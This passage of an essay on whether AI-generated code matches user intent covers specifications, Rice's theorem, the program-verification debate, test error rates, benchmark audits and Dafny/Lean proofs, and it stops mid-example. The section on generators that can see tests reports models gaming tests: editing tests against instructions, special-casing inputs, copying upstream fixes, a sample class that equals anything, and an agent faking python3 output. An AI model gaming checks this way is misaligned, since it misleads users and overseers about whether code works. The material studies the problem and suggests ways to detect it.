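However many automatic checks somebody adds, the last one relies on something that nobody has compared with the intent. In the survey example, a model could formalise the prompt as S_keep, prove that the generated function satisfies it, write ten examples to check S_keep, and write a summary of the request to check the examples. All of these could agree even if the function still left respondent 2 in the data.

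The central step dates back at least to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). They reasoned that because a requirement is informal and a program is formal, there must be a transition between them, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". They thought this was self-evident and were distressed that others disputed it. Lahiri likewise writes that the user is the only oracle, or source of the right answer, for a specification.

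### Two users with the same prompt

The conclusion also follows without a chain of checks. Suppose two people type "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", and everything else the checker can read about them is identical too. One wants [1,2,3,4] from the usual list and the other wants [1,3,4]. The checker gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict on the generated function:

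| Verdict | User who wants [1,2,3,4] | User who wants [1,3,4] |
|---|---|---|
| pass | correct | false pass |
| fail | false fail | correct |

A cleverer checker would do no better, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two users.

Let q be the share of users with the same written record for whom the code is wrong. A checker that passes the code is wrong for a share q of them, and one that rejects it is wrong for 1 − q, so the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two. If one user in ten wants repeated numbers removed entirely, any checker that reads only the record will be wrong for at least one user in ten.

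### Objections to the premises

The two users differ only in what they privately want. If code matched a prompt whenever it did what a competent reader would expect, the same program would be right for both of them. This public standard would also help with a question that *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) raised about large projects, which is whose intention counts if "correct" means "as intended". In Smith's example, the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department asks for nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a wire.

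Nobody has written down the public standard in full either. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that requires a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power and a volume of half a cubic metre. The contract doesn't rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens, and a good refrigerator would violate it if the customer unplugged the appliance or ran a toaster inside. Readers use common sense to interpret such a contract. A machine would need an explicit substitute, which could be wrong. The advantage of a public standard is practical, since many people can judge what a competent reader would expect. But the user with the survey would still get the wrong list, even if the code were certified against that standard.

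It is harder to deny that a machine needs explicit information. A language model can judge code directly from the prompt, without a formal specification, but two users who want different things could still give it the same record. That record can contain much more than a prompt. Suppose it includes a note about last year's spoiled survey, and 99% of users with such a note want repeated numbers removed. A checker that reads the note and rejects the generated function for not doing this is wrong for only 1% of those users.

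Any explicit object may misstate the intent, but this claim is weak because it doesn't say how likely an error is. Smith describes a program that splits a number C into factors A and B and provably satisfies its specification, A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, when its author wanted 2 and 7. The author then rules out 1 as a factor, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 would fix this, although no program could then satisfy the specification for a prime such as 13. Smith concludes that good specifications are hard to write. But each correction removes a real error, and he accepts that people often find such errors while attempting a proof.

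Errors are less likely when the specification is short enough to read carefully. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) accepts that a machine can't do the whole job, and proposes that a person check the short, readable end of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical end. This suits a one-line requirement like lean-zip's much better than a payroll. De Millo and colleagues mention the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and one for downhill.

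A second program or specification can also be useful evidence, even if it might be wrong. When independently written programs or specifications agree, an error is less likely, though they may all share one misreading. De Millo and colleagues observed that independence is hard to keep. When a program fails a check, programmers revise either the program or the specification in light of the other, and after a few rounds the two no longer check each other. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof has value only if the program and the specification have separate origins. This is too strong, because if the user reads the final specification and recognises it as what they wanted, the proof is worth just as much regardless of who wrote the specification or when.

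### How human programmers manage

Businesses and hospitals depend on software written by human programmers, who can't read a client's mind either. Software can therefore be useful without a certificate that it matches the client's intent, and the argument would be wrong if it implied otherwise.

Programmers talk to their clients and fix what users complain about, which brings in the user's own judgement, something a fully automatic check lacks. Smith says people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for some time where they need it, and that they expect it to fail occasionally. He calls a proof of correctness "at best added insurance" on top of that experience.

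People can learn from failures only if somebody notices them and the failures are survivable. Smith was writing about American plans for a missile defence system that would need at least ten million lines of code, and he hoped nobody would ever test it in a real war. The survey has much lower stakes, but its user may never notice the error.

The argument therefore rules out certainty whenever the record is consistent with more than one intent. How much it limits reliability depends on how often users with the same record want different things. Such differences are probably too rare to matter for "return the larger of two numbers", but they could easily matter for "remove duplicates".

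### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a separate limit that applies even if the specification is perfect. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning those that depend only on which output the program returns for each input and on which inputs make it run forever. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

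The proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a function `halts(p, a)` always answered this correctly. Then somebody could write:

```python
def t(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

Suppose `t` runs on its own text. If `halts` classifies `t` as stopping, `t` enters the endless loop. If `halts` classifies `t` as running forever, `t` skips the loop and stops. `halts` is wrong either way, so no such function exists.

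Now suppose that S_keep is exactly what the user wants, and that a checker can decide for every program whether it satisfies S_keep. Take any program q and any input a, and write:

```python
def r(x):
    q(a)
    return list(dict.fromkeys(x))
```

`r` should catch any error that q raises. If q stops on a, `r` goes on to remove the duplicates and satisfies S_keep. If q runs forever, `r` never returns anything and violates S_keep. The checker can't exist, because its verdict on `r` would reveal whether q stops on a, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

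The same construction works for any specification that covers at least one input and that some program satisfies, once that program's code replaces the last line. If endless loops have the property being checked, the last line should instead come from a program that lacks it, and the checker's two answers swap meanings.

It is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct. The generated function has a short proof for lists of any length, because its code contains no q whose behavior is unknown. The theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right yes or no for *every* program. A verifier avoids the problem because it can give up without an answer, which means it rejects some correct programs. A coding agent whose program fails can rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove correct.

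People often confuse these two claims. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, recalls hearing several times that the halting problem makes it impossible to prove software correct. (Strictly, the theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. A computer with 8 GB has a finite number of states, but that number is about 2 to the power of 64 billion, so trying them all is hopeless.)

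Cousot (2015) separates the two limits, treating undecidability as the next challenge once what is to be verified is well defined. Solving one wouldn't solve the other. A machine that could decide the halting problem still couldn't distinguish between the two users with identical prompts, and the halting problem would remain undecidable even if a user answered every question about the survey.

### The dispute over program verification

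Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what proofs of programs can establish. De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that a proof alone settles little, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American group and a Japanese group produced proofs of contradictory results in topology, exchanged them, and could not find an error in either.

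De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to read, so they expected no community to form around them and considered verification "bound to fail". They also doubted that a machine could do the verifying instead. In their scenario, a programmer feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They predicted that for real programs the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

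The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in *Letter to the Editor* (1979). Commenting later on his reply, he credits the paper with excellent observations but objects that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

The prediction of failure was wrong, although the doubts about the effort required remained justified for decades. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that by 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, had proved 8,700 lines of C code correct, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models are now reducing that effort. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days, compared with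 an estimated five to six months without AI. A machine can check such a proof without anyone reading it line by line, so boredom is a much weaker objection than it was in 1979, though the people who rely on the result still have to read the specification.

Smith was concerned with whether the specification fits the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a large group of Soviet missiles. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and ordered no counter-attack. Smith argues that both a program and its specification rest on a model of the world, and that a proof shows only that the program and specification are compatible. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness".

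The moon and the factoring program illustrate different kinds of failure. The author of the factoring program wanted 2 and 7 but wrote a specification that also allowed 1 and 14, so the specification didn't match the intent. The designers at Thule may have specified exactly the response to radar signals that they wanted, but they were wrong about what could cause those signals. In Jackson's terms, the mistake was in the domain knowledge E. Asking the designers to confirm the specification probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake, since they hadn't thought of the moon.

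The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, which people can reason about deductively, while a program causes events in a physical machine. A physical machine can always fail, so deduction can't guarantee what a program will do when it runs. One of Fetzer's targets was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that programming is an exact science because pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Hoare had added "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley later complained that people kept leaving those words out.

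In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and insisted that their field had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer, who called them "the Gang of Ten", replied that absolute proofs apply only to abstract objects, while claims about physical machines are never conclusive. The two sides therefore disagreed little about what a proof can do. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted by egdaylight).

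Barwise gave the most helpful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, arguing that all proofs in applied mathematics are about models, and that their conclusions hold in the world only as far as the model fits. This includes proofs about programs, though models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines. Barwise thought it was harder to model the surroundings and the users, and called it "a piece of cake" to model the computer or the solar system by comparison.

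A trivial case refutes Fetzer's strongest claim, that nobody can prove anything about a running program. Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer* that if a specification allows every possible behaviour, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, even if the machine running it is broken. Such a specification is useless to a user.

Whether a program meets a useful specification still depends on the physical machine and the software underneath it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes feeding many unusual inputs to a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The seL4 developers test their verified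 code, partly to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) summarises Gavran's recent reassessment of the 1979 paper. Gavran finds that the 1979 paper's technical objections have aged worst, because language models are quickly making automatic proof more practical. The translation from informal requirements to a specification remains unverified, although languages such as Quint let people explore edge cases interactively. Gavran thinks the 1979 paper's strongest point is that reliable engineering also needs peer review, reuse of proven designs and several layers of defence.

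Gavran is less persuasive in dismissing the fear that a "VERIFIED" stamp would lead engineers to neglect other safeguards. Gavran argues that this fear assumes the worst about engineers and their tools, but De Millo and colleagues had a real example. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to come with a proof. If a specification had overlooked a case, the program would have had nothing to fall back on.

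## What passing tests show

Most people who check generated code run tests and never see a proof. The code either matches the prompt or doesn't, and the tests either pass or fail, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | The code matches the prompt | The code doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | true pass | false pass |
| The tests fail | false fail | true fail |

Whoever runs the tests sees only whether a program passes and must infer from that whether it matches the prompt. This inference depends on three numbers. Let m be the share of candidate programs, before any testing, that match the prompt. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of non-matching programs that pass, and b the false-fail rate, the share of matching programs that fail.

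### The value of a pass

Suppose a is 20% and b is 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the rates for most test suites. A model writes 1,000 programs for an easy task, which it gets right 70% of the time, and 1,000 for a hard task, which it gets right 5% of the time:

| | Easy, match | Easy, no match | Hard, match | Hard, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 630 | 60 | 45 | 190 |
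| Fail | 70 | 240 | 5 | 760 |

On the easy task, 630 of the 690 passing programs match, so a pass gives 91% confidence in a match. On the hard task it gives only 19% (45 of 235), even though the tests are just as good. In general,

P(match | pass) = m(1 − b) / (m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a)

Most programs that pass on the hard task are wrong because so many of the programs tested are wrong to begin with. For about 91% of the passing programs to be correct, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 20% to roughly 0.5%.

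How to interpret a failed test also depends on m. The better the model, the more likely it is that the test is wrong rather than the program. On the easy task, 70 of the 310 failing programs match the prompt. If the model were right 99% of the time, 107 programs in 1,000 would fail, and 99 of those would match the prompt.

Coding agents rarely stop at the first failure, and this matters most on hard tasks. Suppose an agent writes a fresh program each time, up to ten times, and keeps the first one that passes. Each attempt has a 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% chance of producing a wrong program that passes, a 4.5% chance of producing a right one that passes, and a 76.5% chance of failing. (The confidence in a match was also 19%, by coincidence.) All ten attempts fail with probability 0.765¹⁰, or about 7%. In the other 93% of cases the agent delivers a program, which is wrong 190 times out of 235. Retrying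 therefore raises the chance of accepting wrong code from 19% to about 75%, and the chance of accepting right code from 4.5% to 18%.

If the attempts are independent, a program that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. But with ten attempts, the user almost always gets a program that has passed, and four times out of five it is wrong. Real agents also read the error messages between attempts, which can lead them to repair the program or to tailor it to the test.

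The rates a and b also depend on which mistakes the programs make, so they can differ for the same test suite. If the only test for `remove_duplicates` is [5,7,9], every program that keeps one copy of each number passes. For the survey user, keeping one copy is a mistake, and the false-pass rate for that mistake is 100%. If a model bases the tests on the same misreading as the code, the tests can pass the wrong function and fail the right one.

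### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval, the set of short Python problems that many of the studies above used, originally had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded the suite about 80-fold. It used a language model to generate new inputs, altered those to produce many more, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from about 88% to 76%, so roughly one in seven of its passing programs had been wrong. The EvalPlus team also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. More inputs alone would not have exposed these, because the expected outputs came from the same solutions.

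Larger benchmarks mostly reuse existing tests. SWE-bench gives an agent a real project and an issue (a report of a problem in the project). The agent must write a patch (a set of changes to the code), which the benchmark grades with the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human experts screened, and SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

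In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. One faulty task, from the flipt project, required a cache that saves results for reuse, but the tests covered only what happens when the cache runs into an error. An agent could therefore pass with a `setJSON` that saves nothing and a `getJSON` that always reports finding nothing.

Insufficient tests were the main defect in 34 tasks, or about 5%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, another audit of the same benchmark, gives a similar range. For 9.4% of the tasks, weak test coverage was the problem its software engineers chose most often, while a review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. These are shares of tasks whose tests would miss some errors, and most programs may not contain those errors. The false-pass rate could be lower than 5% for a careful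 agent, or much higher for one that looks for gaps in the tests.

Dan and colleagues also cite studies in which many patches that passed SWE-bench behaved differently from the developers' fix. Such a difference is weaker evidence of error, since a user may accept more than one behaviour. Tests based on a developer's fix also tend to miss whatever that developer took for granted, including security, which is why so many working programs in BaxBench and SusVibes were unsafe.

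### Correct programs that fail

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
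| Tests check behaviour the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, shows the first fault. The issue was a request for diagrams that use Python's type hints. The developers happened to put part of their solution in a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem correctly but chooses another name gets an import error before any test of its diagrams runs.

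The second fault affected a task from sympy, a mathematics library. The developers had fixed three problems with one function in a single patch. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed that bug and still failed.

The 59.4% makes SWE-bench Verified look worse than it is, because OpenAI picked tasks that a good model kept failing, and faulty tests are concentrated among such tasks, as the 99% example showed. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, so even if every unaudited task is sound, 16% of the full 500 are faulty. That is well above the 5% to 10% previously estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation, although OpenAI and Epoch AI may have defined flaws differently.

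Dan and colleagues found even more false fails in SWE-Bench Pro. In 141 tasks, the main defect was a test that required something the instructions never mentioned, and in 15, the instructions contradicted the tests. In one case, agents followed the instructions by using a folder's name and reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample` because the developers' code removed the `.app` ending. In other tasks, any unrelated failure in the same test file caused a correct patch to be rejected.

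To repair an instruction, an engineer added the missing requirement. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' patch, then wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed. This is a good check for false fails because it shows that a careful reader can pass by following the instruction. It is much less useful for catching false passes. The final check for those confirmed that an empty patch fails every task in the set, but it would not catch the do-nothing cache in flipt, which was not an empty patch. The team removed the tasks where reviewers had noticed weak tests, but tasks with weak tests that nobody noticed could remain.

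Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used its failures and GPT-5.6's to find tasks that needed repair or removal. Still, most of the apparent limit on the best models' performance came from the tests.

Passing a faulty test can be suspicious. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. That information came from its training data, which would not include such details about a project that isn't on the internet.

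### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes enter the shared code, and they can judge a change on much more than whether it passes its tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers would not accept.

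If a maintainer rejects code that passed the tests, the pass wasn't necessarily false. Maintainers disagree, and they also reject working code that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. Human contributors also normally get comments and a chance to revise, while a benchmark grades the first attempt.

FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, includes the maintainers' judgement in its grading. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed the faults that would make them reject a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many further criteria, such as readability, it meets.

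One task asks for a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and for the program to use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the other lines to the stream directly. With a made-up message, the pattern is:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes data.\n";
std::cerr << "Make a backup first.\n";
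```

The user sees the same warning as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING()`. But if a programmer later changes that function to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file. The maintainer cited this as a reason for rejecting the code. No test of the current output can detect the fault, and a set of accepted input–output pairs can capture it only if the output y includes the source code. That is a reasonable definition of y for a maintainer, but a user who needs a script once may not care about the fault.

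Before anyone uses a FrontierCode task, its author tests the grading by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, then checking whether a valid but unusual one is rejected. Another model can also adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, which would let the agents that failed the pylint task pass, but it may also adapt them to accept a real mistake. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false-pass rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, although elsewhere they apply the same figure to all grading errors.

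Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives agents short prompts and also grades them on what a thorough programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug and a neighbouring part of the code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. At launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. These scores include partial credit for quality, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. The tasks also differ from those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks isn't a false-pass rate.

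Merging doesn't guarantee that code is correct either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. When reviewing the merged code, Cognition often found subtle edge cases and, in one project, a security hole.

### When the generator can see the tests

So far the wrong programs have passed by luck. A model that can read the tests may write code to satisfy them and neglect the request. Take the first two tests in the opening example, one expecting [1,2,3,4] and the other expecting [1,3,4] from the same list. No honest function can pass both, but this one does:

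```python
class Agreeable(list):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def remove_duplicates(x):
    return Agreeable(x)
```

The code returns the list with its duplicates still in it, wrapped in a new type that counts as equal to anything. GPT-5 did much the same in an experiment in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). Given a test that required one error code to equal two different strings, it wrote an error code that was equal to every string.

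The researchers made such tests on purpose. In a "one-off" version of a task, they changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In a "conflicting" version, they kept the right answer and added a wrong one for the same input. They told the models to follow the task description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. The altered test requires a pair outside I, so every program that matches the prompt must fail, and a pass proves that the program departed from the request.

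This holds only if the alteration contradicts the task. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the 349 SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the developers' patch failed the altered tests. They could not run this check on the 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench because those had no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests, against instructions. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognised a particular test and code that counted its own calls so that it could return a different result the second time it received the same input.

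The conditions made a large difference:

| Change | Effect on impossible tasks |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of "pass all tests" (conflicting competition problems) | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Agent may flag a faulty task and stop (conflicting SWE-bench tasks) | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% |
| Agent may submit several times (conflicting SWE-bench tasks) | the average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
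| Agent cannot see the tests (SWE-bench tasks) | passes fell almost to zero |

The results for instructions and flagging suggest that many of these passes came from an agent that had no acceptable way to fail. Ordinary phrases like "make the tests pass" may also be risky, because the agent may take them literally. Repeated submissions raised the honest score on the normal tasks too, from 80% to 83%, so the user has to weigh the two effects.

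Those models date from 2025. For newer ones, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five ordinary benchmarks. Language-model judges looked for evidence that an agent had knowingly exploited the benchmark to get its pass. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one such run was:

| Model | Tasks compared | With exploitation |
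|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The drop at the end is probably real, at least for Claude. On the same 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a rate of 67%. But the runs differed in how much of the project's history and the internet an agent could access, so the table does not separate changes in the models from differences in their set-ups.

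In most of the exploitation on SWE-Bench Pro, the agents found the developers' real fix in the project's version history and copied it. Copying doesn't produce wrong code, and the result may match the prompt perfectly, but the pass is poor evidence that the agent can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet. When Dan and colleagues blocked access for a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, it solved only 237 of them.

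With other exploits, passing tests are no evidence about the code. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that edits no source files and replaces the `python3` program with one that prints "PASSED". It got full marks under the original grading, which ran in the agent's own environment. They now copy only the agent's patch into a clean environment and run the tests there.

Cheating seems to affect recent benchmarks with such defences less. *OWE-Bench* (2026) ran 14 models through 2,912 attempts and gave a zero to any attempt whose final product contained a deliberate cheat. This rule changed the scores of eight attempts, and the models' ranks would have been the same without it. More than eight attempts involved cheating, but the others had already scored zero.

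Training can teach a model to pass tests without solving the task. When developers reward programs that pass, a false pass gets the same reward as a true one. If special-casing a test is easier than solving the task, the model gets more practice at special-casing. Luo and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report that its agents looked for answers through unintended routes during training, and that the company responded by restricting their access to files and networks. Even without training, choosing the best of many attempts by test score favours programs that exploit a gap in the tests, such as the database that could return only its benchmark's own data.

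### Hidden tests and random inputs

Hiding the tests prevents a model from tailoring its code to them, but it also removes information about what the user wants. The agents in the pylint task would have known to call their function `get_annotation` if they had seen the test. Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding the tests lowered the models' scores on the normal, possible tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't stop the special-casing. A user can get some of both benefits by showing the agent a few examples and hiding others.

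Property-based testing makes tailoring harder in another way. Instead of listing inputs and answers, the programmer states a property that every output should have, and the computer tries it on many random inputs. The technique became popular through QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes released in 2000. For the survey user, a simple version looks like this:

```python
for _ in range(10_000):
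    x = random.choices(range(10), k=8)
    y = remove_duplicates(x)
    assert all(x.count(n) == 1 for n in y)
    assert all(n in y for n in x if x.count(n) == 1)
```

Each list has eight random digits, and about 98% of them contain a repeat, so the function that keeps one copy will almost certainly fail on the first or second list. But if the programmer draws numbers up to a billion instead, the chance that any of the 10,000 lists contains a repeat is less than 1 in 3,000, so the wrong function will almost certainly pass.

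Random testing, unlike a handful of chosen examples, lets a tester estimate an upper limit on a program's failure rate. A program that fails on a share f of inputs passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − f)^N, which is below 5% once f exceeds about 3/N. If a program passes all of 10,000 such tests, the tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, as long as the program doesn't detect that it is being tested.

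The conclusion covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. The faulty `can_arrange` fails on about one in 400,000 random orders of ten numbers, so it would pass all 10,000 such tests more than 97% of the time. It would still fail on every list of readings from a replaced meter.

Random inputs also need an oracle. Lahiri points out that even the expected output of a single test is a small formalisation of what the user wants. A programmer who is only making old code faster can use the old program as the oracle, and a compression program can be checked by decompressing its output. For new behaviour, the user's wishes are often the only thing to compare with. The two assertions in the loop above are S_drop. If they were S_keep instead, the function that leaves respondent 2 in the survey would pass on the same 10,000 lists.

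## What a machine-checked proof shows

Ten thousand random tests can easily miss a fault that affects one list in 400,000. A proof covers every list, but it shows only that the code meets the specification the verifier checked, and only if all the proof's assumptions are true.

This program, written in Dafny, returns the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
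  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and `|a|` is the length of the list. The postconditions are that the result `m` is one of the entries and that no entry is larger. The `invariant` lines are conditions that hold before and after every pass through the loop.

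Dafny derives a set of logical claims from the code, including these:

1. The invariants hold when the loop starts, with m = a[0] and k = 1.
2. If they hold and k < |a|, they still hold after one more pass.
3. If they hold and k has reached |a|, both postconditions hold.
4. The difference |a| − k shrinks with every pass and never drops below zero, so the loop ends.

An automatic solver then looks for values that would make a claim false. The second claim would be false if a pass left m smaller than one of the entries read so far, but no pass can, because the loop sets m to a[k] whenever a[k] is larger. Dafny accepts the program once the solver has ruled out a counterexample to every claim.

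The programmer usually has to supply the invariants. Deleting `invariant m in a` doesn't change how the program behaves, but Dafny then rejects it because the first postcondition no longer follows from the third claim. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) calls such annotations a barrier because most developers have never learned the logic behind them. It also mentions CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

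Lean relies on a small checker called the kernel. Whoever writes a Lean proof has to reduce it to steps that follow a few fixed rules, and the kernel checks every step. Kleppmann considers writing these proofs an ideal job for language models because their hallucinations do no harm. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

With either tool, a successful proof has the form

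A ⊢ (x, p(x)) ∈ S, for every x that meets the precondition

where A stands for the assumptions. The program then matches the prompt if the assumptions are true, S lies within the user's set I, and the precondition covers every input the user cares about. The verifier checks none of these three conditions.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything it takes for granted:

| Part of the trusted base | What can go wrong |
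|---|---|
| Specification, with all its definitions | It allows something the user would reject |
| Axioms and other assumptions | One of them is false |
| Model of the program or machine | The real one behaves differently |
| Unverified code around the verified part | It loses or corrupts data |
| Compiler and runtime | They introduce errors into correct code |
| Checker | It accepts an invalid proof |
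| Hardware | It fails |

A proof about compiled machine code removes the compiler from this list, but then depends on a model of the processor.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, to see which parts fail in practice. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tools could report success when the prover had crashed.

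In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. CompCert's bugs were in its trusted base, which includes the parts that the proof didn't cover and the model of the PowerPC processor. That model didn't limit the size of a number inside an instruction. The researchers found errors in the middle of every other compiler, but none in the middle of CompCert, which the proof covered.

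Some proofs concern a copy of the program rather than the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Anyone can confirm such a bug by running the original code. A proof that the Lean version has no bugs would be harder to apply to the original code, because the model may have mistranslated it.

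Definitions can mislead a reader even when every step of the proof is valid. Suppose a Lean file defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, without excluding 1. The kernel will correctly accept a proof that 1 is "prime". Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built six small flawed files, all of which compiled. A command that lists a proof's axioms exposed two, and a separate re-check exposed a third. The other three relied on misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check.

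This problem is easier to solve when a trusted statement already exists. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate program confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Readers therefore need to check only one short statement, which other people had already written. By contrast, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

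### Three questions about a verified program

A prompt for new code rarely comes with a trusted statement of what the code should do, so a model often writes both the specification and the program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, ask three questions about the result:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the separate specification?
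3. Does the specification capture what the user meant?

Their example is a request to return the maximum of a list. The specification defines a predicate, a condition that is true or false of given values, and the program is supposed to mention it in a postcondition. Here is a simple version in which it doesn't:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(a: seq<int>, m: int) {
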